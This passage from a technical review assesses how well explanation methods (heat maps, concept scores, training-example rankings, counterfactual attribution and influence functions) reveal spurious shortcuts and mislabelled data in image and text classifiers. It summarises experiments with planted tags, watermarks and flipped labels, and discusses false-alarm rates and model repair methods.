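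Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to mark the tag whether or not the model uses it. SSIM may also have inflated the scores, because it favours mostly dark maps and the ideal map is blank outside the tag. In either case, an engineer who sees a highlighted tag has reason to run a test like the spurious score, but not to reject the network.

The stripes gave similar results to the tag, but known-signal scores for the blurred background fell to between 0.13 and 0.35. A heat map only marks locations, so even a perfect one would direct the engineer to the background without showing her that the problem was blur. The blur figures are also less certain than those for the tag. For hand X-rays, the paper discusses scores of 0.13 to 0.21, but a separate table in its appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. The paper does not explain the difference.

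### Concept scores and training examples

Concept scores can identify a property such as blur, but somebody has to think of the concept first. For the hand X-rays, the researchers chose as concepts the parts that a radiologist inspects to judge age: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. A radiologist marked these regions on the images. The researchers also defined a concept for each planted signal.

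When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripes by name, the concept scores revealed the faulty model's reliance on them and gave no false alarms for the sound models. The scores did not reveal reliance on blur, even though it was also tested by name. When the researchers left out the planted signals and compared only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no significant difference between the faulty and the sound model. A test on a handful of concepts can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it gives the engineer nothing to act on. A chart of the scores for finger joints and wrists would look normal even though the network relied on the tag.

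A program might propose the concepts instead. The researchers tried ACE, a method that cuts pictures into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

Rankings of training examples had a different weakness. When the researchers gave a faulty model a picture with the planted tag, more of the top-ranked training examples also had the tag, so a developer looking for it would see it repeatedly. But a common way to check such a ranking is to measure the share of top examples in the same class as the test picture. Because all the tagged training pictures came from one class, this share rose when the model relied on the tag. A developer who did not suspect the tag would see a list full of pre-puberty hands for a pre-puberty hand and might trust the model more.

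Adebayo and colleagues' advice is therefore limited to visible signals that the developer already suspects. For a heat map, she should use a picture that contains the signal and explain the model's output for the class associated with it. For concept scores, she should test the signal by name against that class. For a ranking, she should start from a test picture that contains the signal.

### How much two sound models differ

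The researchers also conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heat maps give no indication of an unknown tag or stripe. This follows for guided backpropagation, since its scores of 0.64 to 0.75 mean that the maps of faulty and sound models looked similar. It doesn't follow for the other methods, which scored only 0.35 to 0.39 on bone age. That is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the faulty and sound models did produce different maps of plain X-rays, as a warning would require.

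This difference could reveal a fault only if it is larger than the usual difference between sound models. Training begins from random weights, so two networks trained on the same clean data end up with different weights and may produce different maps. If two sound models typically score 0.37 against each other, then a score of 0.37 between a faulty and a sound model is not evidence of a fault. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind from different random starting points, so they could have compared sound models with one another, but they report only averages for the three measures.

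An earlier study of chest X-rays suggests that the harmless variation is large. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, trained two networks of the same design separately on the same pictures, with no planted defect. The two networks' SmoothGrad maps had an average SSIM of 0.176 on pictures of collapsed lungs and 0.270 on pictures of pneumonia. Gradient and integrated gradients also stayed below 0.5. By comparison, the SmoothGrad score of 0.39 on bone age would mean that the faulty model's maps resembled the sound model's *more* than two ordinary models' maps resemble each other. The pictures and networks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they remove any reason to read 0.39 as a sign of a defect.

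Similar variation appears in other kinds of data. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in some random aspect of training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. They compared pairs of networks that had nearly equal accuracy and gave the same answer for the same input, counting how many of the most important features each pair shared. On tables of measurements, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest. On images, it mattered less which aspect of training varied. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40–60% of the most important units differed between versions of a text classifier trained with different random seeds.

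To settle the matter, researchers would need many sound and many faulty models, all trained from different starting weights, to see whether the faulty ones differ consistently from the sound ones, beyond the variation among the sound ones. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) ran this control in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, in direct reply to Adebayo and colleagues. They trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes, using a small square, a stripe or added noise as the planted signal. They then trained a separate classifier to tell faulty from sound networks by their explanations, using 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and guessing would give 0.5.

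The most telling results come from plain pictures of shapes that never carried the signal. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 59–69% of the time on one set of shapes and 98–100% on another. So the maps of faulty networks can differ systematically from those of sound ones, even when the signal is absent and unrelated to the class. People looking at the same maps would see no obvious sign of the fault.

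Cardozo and colleagues also found that the cause-for-concern measure gave ideal heat maps and random noise nearly the same score (0.991 and 0.996). SSIM usually gives unrelated noise a score near zero, so these values probably depend partly on how the researchers scaled the maps, which is another reason not to infer much from a single score.

Their result shows that explanations can contain information about an unsuspected signal, but it does not show that the engineer could use it. The classifier was trained on 70 networks with the same fault it had to detect. The engineer has one knee network and no sound version to compare it with, and she does not know which fault to train a classifier on. A harder test would be to train the classifier on networks that rely on squares or stripes, then check whether it can identify networks that rely on something else.

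### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested people. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked them to judge a classifier of dog breeds. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, on the same scale from 1 to 5 as the earlier testers. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw concept scores and some saw influential training examples, while a control group saw only the model's predictions. That group was missing from the 2020 study, and it makes it possible to measure uplift. The researchers also warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the rest nothing. These were the median ratings:

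| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Those who had a warning but no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one. Among participants with heat maps, the warning did not change the median ratings. Concept scores may have worked better because they name each concept, so participants warned about a possible tag could look for it in the chart, whereas they would still have had to interpret a heat map.

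The results for people without a warning are slightly better than the paper's summary suggests. With SmoothGrad or concept scores, their median rating was 3 for the faulty model and one point higher for the sound one, while the control group's median was 4 for both. Perhaps some participants sensed that something was wrong. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may still release the model. A median on a five-point scale can also move by a whole point when a few people change their answers. People shown training examples gave every model a median rating of 3, so the examples made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

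Some participants may not have studied the explanations closely. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 87% of the people shown an attention check hidden in the explanations failed it. The researchers concluded that they had hidden the check too well, but a signal the developer does not suspect can also be hard to notice in an explanation.

### Programs that look for the signal

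More recent methods rely less on a person noticing something odd in a picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which can reveal reliance on cues that people cannot see, such as whatever lets a network infer a patient's sex from a brain scan. OSCAR compares three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, which serves as the baseline, and one trained to predict the patient's sex. For each network, it divides the pictures into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and combines the rankings across the whole test set. If the tested network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the baseline's does, the tested network is probably using the same cues as the sex predictor.

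Achara and colleagues found that OSCAR's results were stable across random seeds and reflected how strong the planted association between sex and diagnosis was in the training data. But OSCAR needs a label for the suspected attribute on every training picture. A developer can therefore use it to confirm that a model relies on cues nobody can see, but only if she already suspects the attribute.

Several methods from 2026 try to find biases that the developer has not already suspected. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) breaks a vision model's internal activations into concepts without using bias labels, and scores each concept as a possible shortcut. It tests the scoring on standard datasets with known biases, including Waterbirds, where the background predicts the type of bird. Suppressing the suspect concepts substantially raised accuracy on the group of pictures where the model had done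 worst. This is good evidence that a program can find a bias nobody has specified, though the researchers already knew the biases in these datasets, which are strong and simple.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) applies a similar idea to natural defects. It maps the links between concepts inside a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and looks for features that the network relies on to identify a class but that would rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. In a network trained on ImageNet, the method found possible spurious features for the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" without anyone having to inspect heat maps.

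Such proposals still need testing, and *UNMASK* (2026) includes a test for text classifiers. The program proposes possibly spurious features of the wording, writes each as a precise rule, and keeps those that pass a statistical check. It then makes minimal edits to the text to see whether the classifier's answer changes, much as the spurious score is measured by adding a tag. In a task where a classifier judges whether one sentence contradicts another, the program rediscovered known shortcuts, such as treating negative words as a sign of contradiction. The edits also showed that BERT exploited certain features associated with contradiction while a related model, RoBERTa, did not. Analyzing correlations in the data alone would have missed this difference, because a correlation harms only the models that learn to use it.

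*SPELUNKA* (2026) does not even need a defined task. It searches for unexpected associations in models that match pictures with text, and it found that one such model associated smiling with the phrase "good person". It repeated the analysis on a second collection of photographs to check that the associations came from the model and not from the first collection. Of the 15 associations large enough to compare, 14 had the same direction in both collections.

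That agreement makes it unlikely that the associations were accidents of the first collection, but it cannot show which of them are defects. Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes knowledge of the task. Few people would defend a model that used smiling as evidence of good character, but medical images can be harder to judge. A chest tube in an X-ray is a real sign that a patient has had a collapsed lung, yet a network that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not been treated.

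## Scores tied to how the model behaves

Many of the scores so far measure how closely a heat map matches an expected picture. These scores are weak because the expected picture does not depend on what the network has learned. Suppose the hospital tag determines one knee network's answer on nearly every X-ray, but determines another's only in close cases. The expected map for both networks is a bright tag on a dark background. A method that marks the tag equally brightly for both gets a perfect score, but the hospital cannot tell from its maps which network is more dangerous.

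The network's behaviour is a better standard for judging explanations. Researchers can vary how much a network relies on a shortcut and check whether the explanation changes accordingly. They can count how often an explanation flags a real defect and how often it raises a false alarm. They can also remove whatever the explanation exposed and check whether the network improves.

### Reliance by degrees

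*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2022) describes an early behavioural test that used text. The researchers inserted special words into some of a classifier's training texts. In the simplest case, each of two words indicated a different label. In harder cases, a word counted only if another word was also present, or the order of two words decided the label. After confirming that the classifier had learned to follow the inserted words, the researchers ranked the words of each text by attribution score and checked whether the inserted words came top. Some popular versions of attribution methods did badly even with the simplest shortcut. The best method also varied with the model and the task, so the researchers advised developers to repeat the test for each new combination.

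That test uses only classifiers that follow the shortcut, so it cannot show whether an attribution score falls when a model relies on the shortcut less. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, tested explanations across a range of reliance. Their own method produces concept scores for a black-box model by covering things up. To find out whether a network uses smiles to recognise men, it works as follows:

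1. A separate model that matches pictures with text picks the 50 photographs that best fit the description of a smiling person.
2. The same model finds the patches of each photograph that best match the description, usually about 7% of the picture.
3. A program hides those patches. It tries several fillings, such as blur, black or noise, and keeps the one that best removes the smile according to the matching model.
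4. The network classifies both versions, and the program records how far its output for "man" drops.

The score for a concept $c$ is the average drop divided by its standard deviation $s_c$:

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{s_c K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl[M(x_i) - M(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr]$$

Here $K$ is the number of photographs, $M$ is the network's output, $x_i$ is a photograph and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the same photograph with the concept hidden. Dividing by $s_c$ lowers the score of concepts with erratic effects.

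Tokas and colleagues first compared these scores with a ground truth they obtained by blacking out each concept in photographs with outlined features. For one network trained on celebrity faces, the rank correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.32 for TCAV, the concept method that tested for stripes in zebras. But this ground truth favours the new method, which also works by covering things up. The researchers acknowledged this and added a test with a different standard.

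They put a coloured block, with one colour per class, in a fixed place in a share $s$ of the training images. They trained a separate classifier for each share from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points, and measured its reliance on the block by the gap

$$\Delta(s) = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{acc}_{s}$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}$ is its accuracy on pictures without blocks and $\text{acc}_{s}$ is its accuracy when blocks are as common as they were in training. A classifier that gets 95% right with blocks and 70% without them has a gap of −25 points. As the gap widens, the classifier should depend less on real concepts such as smiles and hair, so a good method should give those concepts smaller scores. The researchers averaged the size of the scores over 26 facial concepts, or 103 concepts for a collection of objects and scenes, and correlated the average with the gap. A correlation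 near 1 means that the explanation changed in step with the behaviour.

| Method | Faces | Objects and scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM (ResNet-18) | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM (CLIP) | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM (SigLIP) | 0.66 | −0.63 |

PCBM trains a simpler model to imitate the classifier using named concepts, and takes the simpler model's weights as the explanation. Its three versions recognise the concepts with different networks. The first version's correlation of −0.84 comes partly from a single point, the 100% share, where the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures collapsed and the simpler model's weights became arbitrarily large. The paper is inconsistent about whether the correlation was calculated from the accuracy gap at eleven shares, as in its table of results, or from clean accuracy at four, as in its text. Both quantities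 should fall as blocks become more common, so a positive correlation is the right result in either case.

A more serious limitation is that the test scores only the real concepts and never the block, so a method can pass without exposing the shortcut. A developer with a single classifier would see modest scores for smiles and hair, but could not know that a sound classifier would have given larger ones. The test also does not control for the possibility that hiding random patches would produce a high correlation, since a classifier that depends on the block may react less to *any* change in a clean picture.

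The method did raise plausible suspicions of natural defects. Tokas and colleagues applied it to ten existing image-captioning models, using a list of 79 objects. Ties pushed nine of the models towards words for men, and cakes pushed seven towards words for women. Earlier studies had found similar biases, but only with photographs that people had labelled for gender and objects.

### Alarms about single answers

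A developer must decide whether something is wrong, so researchers can also score a method by counting the decisions it leads to. The detection rate is the share of faulty cases the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases it flags. The 2022 false-alarm measure was only a similarity between two maps and did not count wrong decisions.

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, report both rates for classifiers that take a picture and a text together, such as a chest X-ray and its written report. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, measures how much each part contributes to an answer. Generative models edit the picture and the text until the answer changes, and the classifier then scores every combination of original and edited parts. Suppose that these are its scores for "abnormal", in log-odds:

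| | Original report | Edited report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original X-ray | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Edited X-ray | −1.7 | −2.0 |

Restoring only the X-ray in the edited pair raises the score by 4.5, which is 90% of the 5.0 increase from restoring both the X-ray and the report. Restoring only the report raises it by 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 comes from the combination.

That is not a fault in itself, because the X-ray may contain the decisive evidence. The method therefore looks for answers whose mix of contributions is unusual for that classifier. It measures how far each mix lies from those of a reference set of $n$ inputs and computes a rank:

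$$\alpha = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference inputs at least as unusual}\}}{n + 1}$$

A threshold of 0.10 flags inputs whose rank is 0.10 or lower, meaning they are roughly as unusual as the most unusual tenth of the reference set.

The researchers planted rare shortcuts in two datasets. In one, the classifier had to name handwritten digits, and 2% of the inputs had a corner marker that stood for 0, while another 2% had a line of text that gave the answer away. In the other, 6% of the chest X-rays had a hospital marker that stood for "abnormal". For the test, the researchers kept only shortcut inputs on which the classifier had followed the shortcut despite contrary evidence. These are the percentages that the method flagged:

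| Inputs | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, no shortcut | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Digits, image shortcut | 86.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Digits, text shortcut | 61.9 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| X-rays, no shortcut | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| X-rays, image shortcut | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

At 0.10 the method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, without a false alarm. But each digit group had at most 15 inputs and each X-ray group at most 10. The researchers ran the method three times on each input, so the false-alarm rates at 0.20 amount to two alarms in 45 runs on digits and two in 30 on X-rays. With no false alarms among 10 X-rays, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

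Hasić and colleagues gave the rival methods the same reference inputs and the same rule for what counts as unusual. The comparison uses AUROC, the chance that a random shortcut case looks more unusual than a random clean one, where guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns show how well each method located the planted image shortcut, measured as the overlap between the shortcut and the marked region divided by the total area they cover.

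| Method | AUROC, digits | AUROC, X-rays | Overlap, digits | Overlap, X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual modality attribution | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| InterSHAP | 0.985 | 1.000 | – | – |
| EAGLE | 0.808 | 0.995 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.774 | 0.655 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Input × gradient | 0.713 | 0.460 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MultiViz | 0.681 | 0.675 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| MM-SHAP | 0.438 | 0.360 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

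InterSHAP, which also separates the effects of the picture, the text and their combination, detected the shortcuts about equally well. The new method's advantage is that its edits show the developer what to look at. For example, when an edit removed the hospital marker from one X-ray, the model's answer changed from "abnormal" to "normal".

The method depends on the shortcut being rare. If most of the X-rays had the hospital marker, relying on it would be the classifier's usual behaviour, and the method would have nothing unusual to flag. Hasić and colleagues warn that the method may therefore miss common shortcuts.

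### Alarms about whole models

OSCAR compares the network under test with a baseline and a sex predictor. It can detect common shortcuts because it evaluates the whole model at once. Achara and colleagues rank picture regions for each network, remove the part of the test network's and sex predictor's rankings that the baseline's ranking predicts, and correlate what remains. This partial correlation is high if the test network differs from the baseline in the same regions as the sex predictor does.

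A permutation test checks whether chance could explain the correlation. It randomly reassigns the ranks to regions 10,000 times and recomputes the correlation each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the original. The test covers the whole dataset, so it does not depend on which heat maps a developer inspects.

Achara and colleagues also varied the strength of the shortcut. They trained networks to recognise blond hair using 10,000 celebrity photographs in which almost all the blond people were women and almost all the others were men. With only 50 exceptions, the partial correlation was about 0.96 for one network design and 0.85 for another. As they raised the number of exceptions to 4,000, accuracy rose for the group on which the network did worst, and the correlation fell below zero. For chest X-rays, the correlation fell towards zero.

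A low p-value alone is not a warning sign, because the test is two-sided and strongly negative correlations also produce low p-values. Those correlations appeared when the model relied less on the shortcut. Shuffling also ignores that neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks. Two smooth maps can resemble each other by chance more often than two shuffled ones, so the p-values may be too small.

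A simpler check for bias would have failed on the same networks. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations of the hair-colour networks. For one design, its AUROC was 0.982 with the most biased network and 0.972 with the balanced one, although the balanced network was far more accurate on its worst group. The scores showed that both networks contained information about gender, but not how much either one relied on it.

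### What an alarm is worth

The probability that a flagged model is faulty depends on how common faulty models are, as well as on the method's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a company checks 1,000 models, of which 5% are faulty, with a method that detects 80% of faulty models and raises false alarms on 20% of sound ones. The method would flag 40 faulty models and 190 sound ones, so only about 17% of the flagged models would be faulty.

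- Of the 50 faulty models, the method flags 40.
- Of the 950 sound models, it flags 190.

Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, are right. In a benchmark where half the models are faulty, 80% of the same method's alarms would be right. Tests with planted defects often use equal numbers of faulty and sound models, so they can make a method seem more dependable than it would be in practice.

For this company, detecting every faulty model would raise the share of correct alarms only to 21%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 5% would raise it to 46%. Even without these improvements, the method is useful for deciding what to examine next, because only 10 of the 770 unflagged models are faulty.

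### Watermarks that attract attention anyway

Heat maps may produce many false alarms because they mark whatever stands out in a picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained networks under three conditions:

- **Confounded:** 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the label.
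- **Balanced:** half of each had the watermark, so it was no help.
- **No watermark:** none of the training pictures had one.

The networks trained on confounded pictures learned the shortcut. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on similarly confounded pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The networks trained on balanced pictures scored 0.89 on both kinds of test pictures.

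The researchers then gave every network the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They made heat maps with five methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation with the settings Lapuschkin and colleagues used to find the source tag on horse pictures. Each map's score was the average importance in the watermark's area divided by the average over the whole picture. The score was usually close to 2 with the watermark and close to 1 without it, whether or not the network had learned to rely on the watermark.

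Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the scores. The difference between confounded and balanced training, which a developer wants to detect, explained only 2–3%. Networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark even more importance than the other networks did. An edge detector that used no network also marked it.

Reversing the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, did not change how the pictures looked, and the networks classified them about equally well. But two of the methods now gave less importance to the watermark's area when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did so for both confounded and balanced networks. These methods were apparently responding to the size of the numbers that encode the pixels.

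A second experiment used brightness as the shortcut. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures in the confounded training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this set scored 0.97 on similar pictures but 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Yet four of the five methods gave more importance to brightness in bright pictures and less in dark ones under every training condition. The fifth, deconvolution, is an older method that projects activations back onto the picture. It gave more importance to both bright and dark pictures only when the network had learned the shortcut.

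If a developer rejected every network whose heat map marked the watermark, she would reject sound and faulty networks at nearly the same rate. If the two rates were equal, 5% of the rejected networks would be faulty, the same share as before the test. The heat maps of the horses might also have marked the source tag even if the network had ignored it, so the cutting and pasting is the real evidence that the network used the tag.

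However, a map that highlights the watermark can be faithful even if the network isn't using the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues point out that a network may use a watermark to subtract it from the picture and detect the animal more easily. A developer who inferred a shortcut from the map would then be wrong. The shortcut in their study was also weaker than in the 2022 tests, where every tagged hand X-ray came from one age group, and stronger reliance on it might have made a bigger difference to the maps. The researchers used only one kind of network and discarded the sign of each pixel's score, which can show whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". Even so, all five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance after confounded training, which agrees with the systematic differences that Cardozo and colleagues' classifier detected.

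The same problem can distort tests of explanation methods. A planted tag or square is usually the most conspicuous thing in the picture, so a method that marks conspicuous things will appear to find the defect. Clark and colleagues recommend benchmarks in which the important features blend into the background.

### Repairing the model

If an explanation correctly identifies a shortcut, removing the shortcut should make the model more accurate where the shortcut no longer holds. Researchers usually measure this by dividing the test pictures into groups, such as blond women, blond men, other women and other men. They report the average accuracy across the groups or the accuracy on the worst group.

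Achara and colleagues used OSCAR's regional scores to reduce the influence of image regions that the hair-colour network and the gender predictor both relied on. For one network design, this raised worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they assigned the same scores to the wrong regions as a control, worst-group accuracy averaged 21.1%, so an arbitrary disturbance of the network is unlikely to have helped.

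On chest X-rays, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network but lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in another, although OSCAR had indicated strong reliance on sex. The cues to sex may be spread too widely across the image for this repair to remove them. A repair score can therefore be low because the repair method is ineffective, even if the explanation was right.

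A good score can also have causes other than the explanation. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, compared five ways of correcting networks that rely on a shortcut:

- **DFR** retrains the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- **Group DRO** continues training with extra weight on the groups where the network does badly.
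- **P-ClArC** finds the direction in the network's activations that stands for the shortcut, much as TCAV does, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** finds the same direction and retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- **CFKD** generates counterfactual pictures that change the network's answer. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the picture joins the training set with its original label.

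DFR and Group DRO use no explanation, so they show how much repair is possible without one. In most of the tests, only 1,000 pictures were available for training and validation, and the shortcut matched the label in 98% of at least one class. This left just 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures in each of the smallest groups. The table gives average group accuracy for five of the nine datasets, in per cent:

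| Task and shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colouring, both classes | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colouring, one class | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
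| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, and the methods that use explanations generally did better than the others. On the follicles, the only natural defect the researchers did not alter, CFKD scored only slightly higher than DFR, which used no explanation (83.9% against 82.7%).

CFKD's high scores also depend on its teacher. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a network trained on data without the spurious association. The repair therefore combined the explanations with extra pictures and a model that had already learned the task properly. Researchers could measure how much the explanations contributed by giving the same teacher an equal number of pictures with random edits.

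For the results in the table, the researchers also gave the two ClArC methods labels showing which pictures contained the shortcut, so the scores measure how well the methods remove a known shortcut, not whether an explanation would have found it. A second round of tests came closer to measuring that by using labels from a program that groups heat maps by similarity, the technique that had exposed the padding in the aeroplane pictures. The program produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Some of those took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without prior knowledge of the shortcut could have obtained them.

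With the program's labels, RR-ClArC's score on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. On the squares it rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the labels were less accurate. The researchers attribute such swings to the tiny validation sets, which have only two pictures from each of the smallest groups, too few to choose reliably between versions of a network. Differences of a few points in the table may also be due to chance.

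### Deleting one feature at a time

A repair says more about an explanation if it removes only what the explanation named. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, do this in the picture itself. They describe each input $x$ as a weighted sum of a few patterns $d_j$ from a fixed dictionary, plus a remainder for whatever the patterns miss. One way to score a pattern is to subtract it and see how the output changes:

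$$R_j = f(x) - f(x - \alpha_j d_j)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the pattern's weight in that input. If high-scoring patterns belong to an artefact such as a source tag, the developer can delete them from every input. Schnake and colleagues report that this stops a network from relying on the artefact. It also prevents the reliance from returning by another route, as it might if the developer removed only one internal direction. But the remainder can still contain traces of the artefact, and the deleted patterns may also occur in the object that the network is supposed to recognise.

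For language models, researchers delete features of sparse autoencoders (covered in a later section as auditing tools). *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind called SHIFT. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies of only male professors and female nurses. A person then read descriptions of the features that influenced the classifier, judged which ones concerned gender, and deleted them. The score was the classifier's accuracy on biographies in which gender did not predict profession.

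*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes an automated version called spurious correlation removal. Its score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{edited}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the deletion, and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the spurious signal. If the accuracies are 60%, 80% and 90%, the score is 20/30, or 0.67.

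Such a score can reward a vague explanation. In the packing plant where the classifier relied on blue-rimmed trays, if the explanation were only "the background", the developer would crop out the whole tray. The repair would work, but she would not learn that the rim was the problem and might not check the plant's other classifiers for it. Measuring how much the repair deletes, and comparing the repair with random deletions of the same size, helps separate precise explanations from vague ones.

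SHIFT relies on a person to judge which features are irrelevant to the task, whereas spurious correlation removal, the automated test, ranks features using a classifier trained to recognise the spurious signal. A high score therefore shows that the autoencoder has separated gender from profession well enough for one to be deleted and the other kept, but not that an investigator who had never thought of gender would have picked out those features.

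## Flaws in training data and in inputs

Deleting a shortcut from a model leaves the faulty data in place, and the next model trained on that data may learn the same shortcut. Developers therefore also need to find flaws in the data. Suppose a hospital uses a table of past patients to train a model to predict who is likely to die in intensive care. Some rows give the wrong outcome (a wrong label). Some patients appear twice, or one ward appears under two names. Where a temperature reading is missing, a program has filled the gap with a placeholder such as −1. A column that staff fill in only after a death would be a leaked answer, because it gives away the outcome during training but will be empty when the model has to make a real prediction.

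Other flaws are artefacts of collection, or traces of how people gathered the data. For example, one ward may order more blood tests than another, so a model can infer the ward from the number of tests. Finally, an input may be accurate but unlike the training data, such as a child's record given to a model trained only on adults.

A wrong label affects a single record, so a reviewer needs a list of suspicious records, which rankings of training examples provide. Heat maps do not provide such a list, and they hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues' network had learned a wrong label.

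### The influence of one example

Many such rankings use influence functions. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, the effect of giving a training example $z$ slightly more weight, measured by the loss for another input $z_{\text{test}}$, is

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $\nabla L(z)$ describes how $z$ pulls on the weights. $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a movement, which is small in directions where the other examples hold the weights firmly. $\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})$ then converts the movement into a change in the loss for $z_{\text{test}}$. A negative result means that giving $z$ more weight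 would improve the prediction.

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to remove it and retrain the model, which is far too slow to do for every example. Koh and Liang's estimates, which avoid retraining, closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network whose training had not converged, the correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was still 0.86 on the 100 most influential examples.

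To look for wrong labels, a developer can calculate each example's influence on itself. Ignoring the minus sign, this self-influence is

$$s(z) = \nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The self-influence score of a training example $z$, divided by the number of training examples, estimates how much the loss on $z$ would rise if the developer removed $z$ and retrained. A correctly labelled email usually has similar emails to support its label, so the model would classify it correctly even without training on it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a mislabelled email has little such support, so the model fits it only by adjusting to that particular email. The same adjustment is needed for a correctly labelled but unusual email, so a high score is a reason to check the label, not proof that it is wrong.

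### Flipping labels on purpose

In the standard test, researchers introduce errors by changing some labels at random. They then train a model, rank the examples by score, and count how many of the changed labels a reviewer would find by checking from the top of the list.

Suppose that 100 of a dataset's 1,000 examples have flipped labels, and that 60 of those are among the first 100 examples in the ranking. A reviewer who checks the first 100 would find 60 wrong labels and leave 40 in the data, while one who checks 100 examples at random would find about 10.

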